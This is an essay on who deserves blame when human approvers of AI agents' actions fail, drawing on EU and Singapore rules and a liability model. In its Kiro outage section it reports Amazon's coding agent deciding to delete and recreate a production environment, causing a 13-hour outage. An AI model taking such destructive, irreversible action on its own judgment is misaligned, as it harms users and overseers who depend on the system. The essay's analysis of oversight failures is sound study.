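In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. But while a crumple zone protects the people inside the car, blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the operators had been struggling with confusing information from machines that other people had designed.

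A 2018 case supports this argument but also shows its limits. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted the driver, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency. The company had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because watching the road was her job, but punishing her did nothing about Uber's decision to remove the second person.

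Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. It concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

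If Green is right, an approval gate can make things worse. A company might hesitate to give an unreliable agent access to its customer database, but go ahead because a person must approve each deletion. If that person misses most of the harmful deletions, the customers would have been safer without the gate, because the company would have had to fix the agent or keep it out of the database. A code of duties for approvers could add to the problem by making weak oversight look professional.

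The case for putting the duties on deployers is strong. The deployer chooses the agent's permissions, the approver's workload and what happens to people who refuse to approve an action. It profits from the agent, and it's more likely than the approver to have money or insurance to pay for damage.

But companies act through people. If approvers are never held responsible, an approver faces no consequences for a careless approval unless the deployer, being liable, does something about her work. Elish and Green give good reasons to look beyond the approver when assigning responsibility, but they don't show that every approver is blameless.

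### What developers have to do first

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on users. Companies tell users to review actions and double-check outputs but give them hardly any means of doing so. People also rarely ask whether anyone could oversee a given system effectively.

A duty to check makes sense only if checking is possible, and that often depends on the developer. The developer decides whether the approval screen can show how many records a command will delete, and whether the agent can do a trial run. If the developer improves the screen, every company that uses the agent benefits, while an administrator's workaround for a bad screen helps only her own employer.

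Mitchell and colleagues don't think better tools would be enough, because no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session. They also want deployers to provide training, breaks and shifts. The developer can't know everything that matters, since only the shop knows that it has 40 dummy accounts and that somebody still uses one of them.

The developer and the deployer cannot prevent some failures, even together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for an Australian government department, points out that agents from different organisations can interact in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the shop's approver checks an order properly and a supplier's agent then misreads it, it would be odd to blame her for the result.

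Although developers' duties come first, approvers have duties even before developers have finished, because agents are already deleting records and making payments. An approver with a bad approval screen can still refuse. But a developer who leaves the number 212 off it can't excuse itself by saying the approver should have looked for it.

### The law as it stands

The EU AI Act puts its oversight duties on companies. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under a paragraph of the article reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the provider must either build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of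 its use.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. But being alert to a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

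The European Commission says Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, the text of the Act reproduced by DATUREX also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Neither article puts a duty on the employee who oversees the system. A deployer that appoints someone without training or authority breaks the rule, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They cover only high-risk systems, and the shop's agent probably isn't one.

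The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter sooner. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. Bauer explains that it also requires companies to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

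The directive lets an individual claim compensation for destroyed data that she didn't use professionally, so one of the 212 customers might have a claim against the agent's developer. She would have to argue that the agent was defective, and the developer would reply that the command did what it was written to do. But if she succeeds, the approver's careless click won't reduce what the developer owes her, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for somebody else's contribution to the harm.

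The directive doesn't help her against a shop that merely used the agent badly. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. So she has to rely on national law, which in many countries makes employers pay for mistakes employees make in the course of their work.

Singapore's framework is voluntary and divides accountability more evenly. IMDA holds both the organisation and the people who oversee its agents accountable. Under the framework, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, and users attend training, follow policy and report problems. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC uses agents to draft internal reports. Specialists review the drafts, but a named "use case owner" remains accountable for ensuring suitable oversight.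 The shop could copy this by naming a manager who answers for the approval gate itself.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in part of mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the outage. According to the summary in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers let Kiro make changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo adds that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that the engineer in this case had broader permissions. These details came from anonymous employees.

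Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as extremely limited and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

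Amazon has a point about the permissions. With a properly limited role, neither the agent nor the engineer could have done this damage alone. But "user error" could mean an error by the engineer working with Kiro or by whoever set up a role with too much access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which sounds more like a fault in how the company managed access than in one person's judgement.

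Amazon's remedy also suggests an organisational fault. Afterwards, the company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that neither a person nor an AI should have had that much access without such a review.

IMDA advises giving agents only the access that a task needs, which might have helped here. It also advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, but that wouldn't have helped, since the engineer's own permissions were the problem.

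In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by journalists originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported plan to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

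Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It acknowledged that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. This acknowledgment is a better explanation than "user error" alone because it covers both the mistake and the failure to contain it.

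Amazon does seem to have tightened its reviews more generally. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents about temporary rules that required engineers to get extra approvals and document their changes more fully when working on roughly 335 important retail systems.

Requiring more sign-offs can prevent outages if reviewers have time to review the changes. Otherwise, the rule mostly adds a more senior person to blame. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the preceding months, though the reports don't show whether this left it short of reviewers.

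The public record isn't enough to judge the engineer in the December outage. One would need to know whether Kiro requested approval before it deleted anything, what the request showed, whether the engineer knew about the extra permissions, and whether it was normal to stop and ask a colleague.

### A test for fair blame

An approver deserves blame for a harmful approval if she had the facts, the time, the competence and a real power to refuse. If one of these was missing, she may have an excuse:

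- *Facts.* She knew what the action would do, or could have found out with a reasonable check. Not running a query that takes ten seconds is no excuse.
- *Time.* She could do that check within her normal working hours and her workload limit.
- *Competence.* She could understand what she found.
- *Power to refuse.* Her refusal would have stopped the action and wouldn't have cost her dearly.

This is close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but it leaves out their requirement that the person wants to reduce the risk, because an approver who doesn't care about the customers is a poor overseer but is more blameworthy for her indifference.

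The power to refuse matters most, because an approver who knows she lacks the facts, the time or the competence can still say no. If refusing was safe and she approved anyway, she deserves blame for approving without a check, even if she couldn't have found the fault herself. She has a full excuse if she had no way of knowing that something was missing. Suppose a software bug causes the screen to wrongly show "40 accounts, no payments". If the software had always worked and the company had told her to trust it, she did nothing wrong by relying on it.

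The consequences she would have faced for refusing also matter. The prospect of an awkward conversation with a manager doesn't excuse an approval that exposes 212 people to a serious loss. A realistic fear of dismissal excuses much more, although it doesn't excuse knowingly approving something terrible.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | The screen shows 252 matches beside the developers' list of 40 | The screen shows "remove test accounts", and the approver has no access to the database |
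| **Time** | Twenty minutes, within the daily limit | Two minutes, after 200 other requests |
| **Competence** | A database administrator | A sales employee who can't read the command |
| **Power to refuse** | A refusal stops the deletion and costs her nothing | The manager overruled the last person who refused and cut her bonus |

If the administrator approves the deletion after four seconds under the good conditions, she deserves blame. For a first lapse, the shop might retrain her and have a second person confirm her decisions for a while. If she does it repeatedly, she shouldn't remain an approver. The shop still has to compensate the customers and should ask why its software let one click override such an obvious mismatch.

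If the sales employee approves the deletion under the bad conditions, he deserves little blame. He could have said that he didn't understand the command, but the shop had shown him what happens to people who object. The manager who set up this arrangement deserves much more of the blame. If the shop dismisses the employee but changes nothing else, his replacement will probably approve the next bad deletion.

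Real cases will often fall in between. The administrator may have the skill and the database access to check a deletion, but also an approval screen that shows little about it and a queue that would take an hour more than she has. She could have left the deletion until morning, and she's partly at fault if she knew nobody would mind the delay. The shop is at fault too. Finding that she was careless doesn't make the shop any less responsible for the queue, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them.

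Before disciplining anyone, the deployer should have to show that the four conditions held. It has the logs, the staffing figures and any audit findings, and the approver may have none of these.

Discipline should also depend on what the approver did rather than on the outcome. If two administrators approve deletions without reading them, and only one deletion harms customers, both administrators were equally careless. Compensation will differ because the harm differs. But a company that disciplines only the administrator whose deletion caused harm lets the other keep approving deletions without reading them.

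### How large a penalty can be

Contracts can make a company pay for bad oversight, and Bauer models how large that payment can be. The "penalty" in the model is money that a company pledges to its client, not a punishment for an approver. For example, a firm that sells AI-assisted audits might promise that capable people oversee the AI. The client can't tell from a finished audit whether this is true. But if the firm pledges a large payment for any failed audit, the promise becomes more believable, because a firm without capable people would have to pay too often.

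The client can prove only some of the failures, so the payment for those has to make up for the rest. If *v* is the client's loss and *p* is the chance of proving a failure, the pledge has to be at least *v*/*p*. In Bauer's model,

*p* = *θ* × (1 − *s*)

where *θ* is the basic chance of proving a failure and *s* reflects how far the AI that checks the work makes the same mistakes as the AI that produced it. If *θ* is 0.85 and *s* is 0.4, *p* is 0.51. A loss of $100,000 then calls for a pledge of about $196,000. The firm also has to be able to pay that much, and a court has to be willing to enforce it.

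English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that they would accept capable human backup as such an interest, but only in cases where a pledge would really distinguish capable firms from the others. Whether it would do so depends on how much people expect courts to enforce, so the limit depends on itself:

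next *m* = 1 + 3 × *F*(*m*)

Here *m* is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a pledge of that size would work. The 3 comes from an English case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the standard rate.

If people expect courts to enforce agreed damages of twice the loss, pledges work in about 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38 and eventually to 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, pledges work in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to about 1.03 and then to 1. The dividing line between rising and falling expectations is a multiple of 1.77. At a multiple of 1, no pledge works unless every failure can be proved. A deep and long enough withdrawal of insurance can push expectations below the dividing line, and in the basic model they don't recover when the insurance returns.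 In the United States, the multiple stays at 1 because courts compare agreed damages with the actual or expected loss.

Bauer chose these numbers from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from data. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest the model depends on. A proof checker verified part of the mathematics, but that doesn't show how judges will behave. Bauer also runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a book that draws on this work.

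Little of this applies directly to approvers. Nobody in the model gets tired or reads a command more carefully because the penalty is larger, so it can't show how severely to punish a careless click. But the arithmetic about the chance of proof still applies. If only one careless approval in ten is discovered, a penalty equal to the loss averages a tenth of the loss. For a $100,000 loss, the penalty would have to be $1 million to make up the difference, which no database administrator could pay. If audits uncovered half of such approvals, $200,000 would be enough. She couldn't pay that either, but the shop or its insurer might be able to. Large financial penalties therefore make sense only for companies. For approvers, raising the chance of finding careless work is more useful than raising the punishment for it.

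### Contracts, discipline, certification and licences

| | Who enforces it | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | The other party, in court if necessary | Make a developer or deployer pay | People outside the contract usually can't use it |
| **Employer discipline** | The deployer | Retrain, reassign or dismiss an approver | The deployer may have caused the failure |
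| **Certification** | An independent body | Withdraw a credential | It has little effect unless employers or insurers ask for the credential |
| **Licensing** | The state or a professional board | Bar someone from the work | It is slow and expensive, and reduces the number of approvers |

Contracts work best between companies. IMDA advises deployers to specify in their supplier contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain. The shop could require its supplier to show the number of affected records on every deletion request, and to pay for damage if the number is wrong. Small shops will rarely have the bargaining power to get these terms, so they depend more on product liability law.

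Employers can discipline approvers quickly and already know what the job involves. But a manager who set an impossible workload has a strong incentive to find that the approver was careless. Company policy should therefore include the test for fair blame, and someone other than the approver's manager should apply it. The same policy should protect approvers who refuse in good faith.

Certification could give approvers a reputation of their own, separate from their employer's. A certifying body could test candidates on sample requests with known faults, as laboratories test people who screen cervical slides, and repeat the test every year. Each credential should cover one kind of action, such as database changes or payments, because competence in one kind doesn't carry over to another.

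A general licence to approve agents' actions seems like a bad idea, because it would have to cover so many kinds of work that passing the exam would prove very little about any of them. Where the underlying work already needs a licence, the state can extend the existing rules. A pharmacist who approves an agent's drug order should answer for it as she would for a doctor's. In other work, it is probably enough to rely on employer discipline for ordinary actions and to certify people who approve actions that are both serious and hard to undo. Licensing would become more attractive if companies kept punishing approvers who refuse to approve an action, because an employer can't take a licence away.

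### Should ordinary users be bound?

Someone who lets an agent sort her holiday photographs isn't a professional overseer. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. As Taylor Wessing explains, its definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

A professional code shouldn't bind such users either. They didn't seek the role of reviewer, and nobody trained them for it or pays them for the time a careful review takes. If an approval damages only their own files, they already bear the loss. A line in a manual that makes users "responsible" for reviewing commands shouldn't relieve the developer of responsibility when a typical user couldn't have understood the command.

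Users' agents can also harm other people, for example by sending a stranger's medical details to the wrong address or posting a false accusation. Ordinary negligence law can apply to a user who carelessly approves such an action, as it can to someone who carelessly does it by hand. It would also be reasonable to ask users not to approve an action they don't understand if it could seriously hurt someone else. This requires no expertise, and developers can make it easier by blocking the most dangerous actions by default and showing on the screen when an action affects other people.

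Employees who answer prompts from their own agents at work need somewhat stricter rules, because their employer's customers bear the risk. The shop's employee should complete the training he's given, leave the approval gate on, and pass any request he can't judge to the administrator. If he does all this and a harmful action still gets through, the shop should answer for it, but he should answer for his own choice if he switches the gate off because the prompts annoy him.
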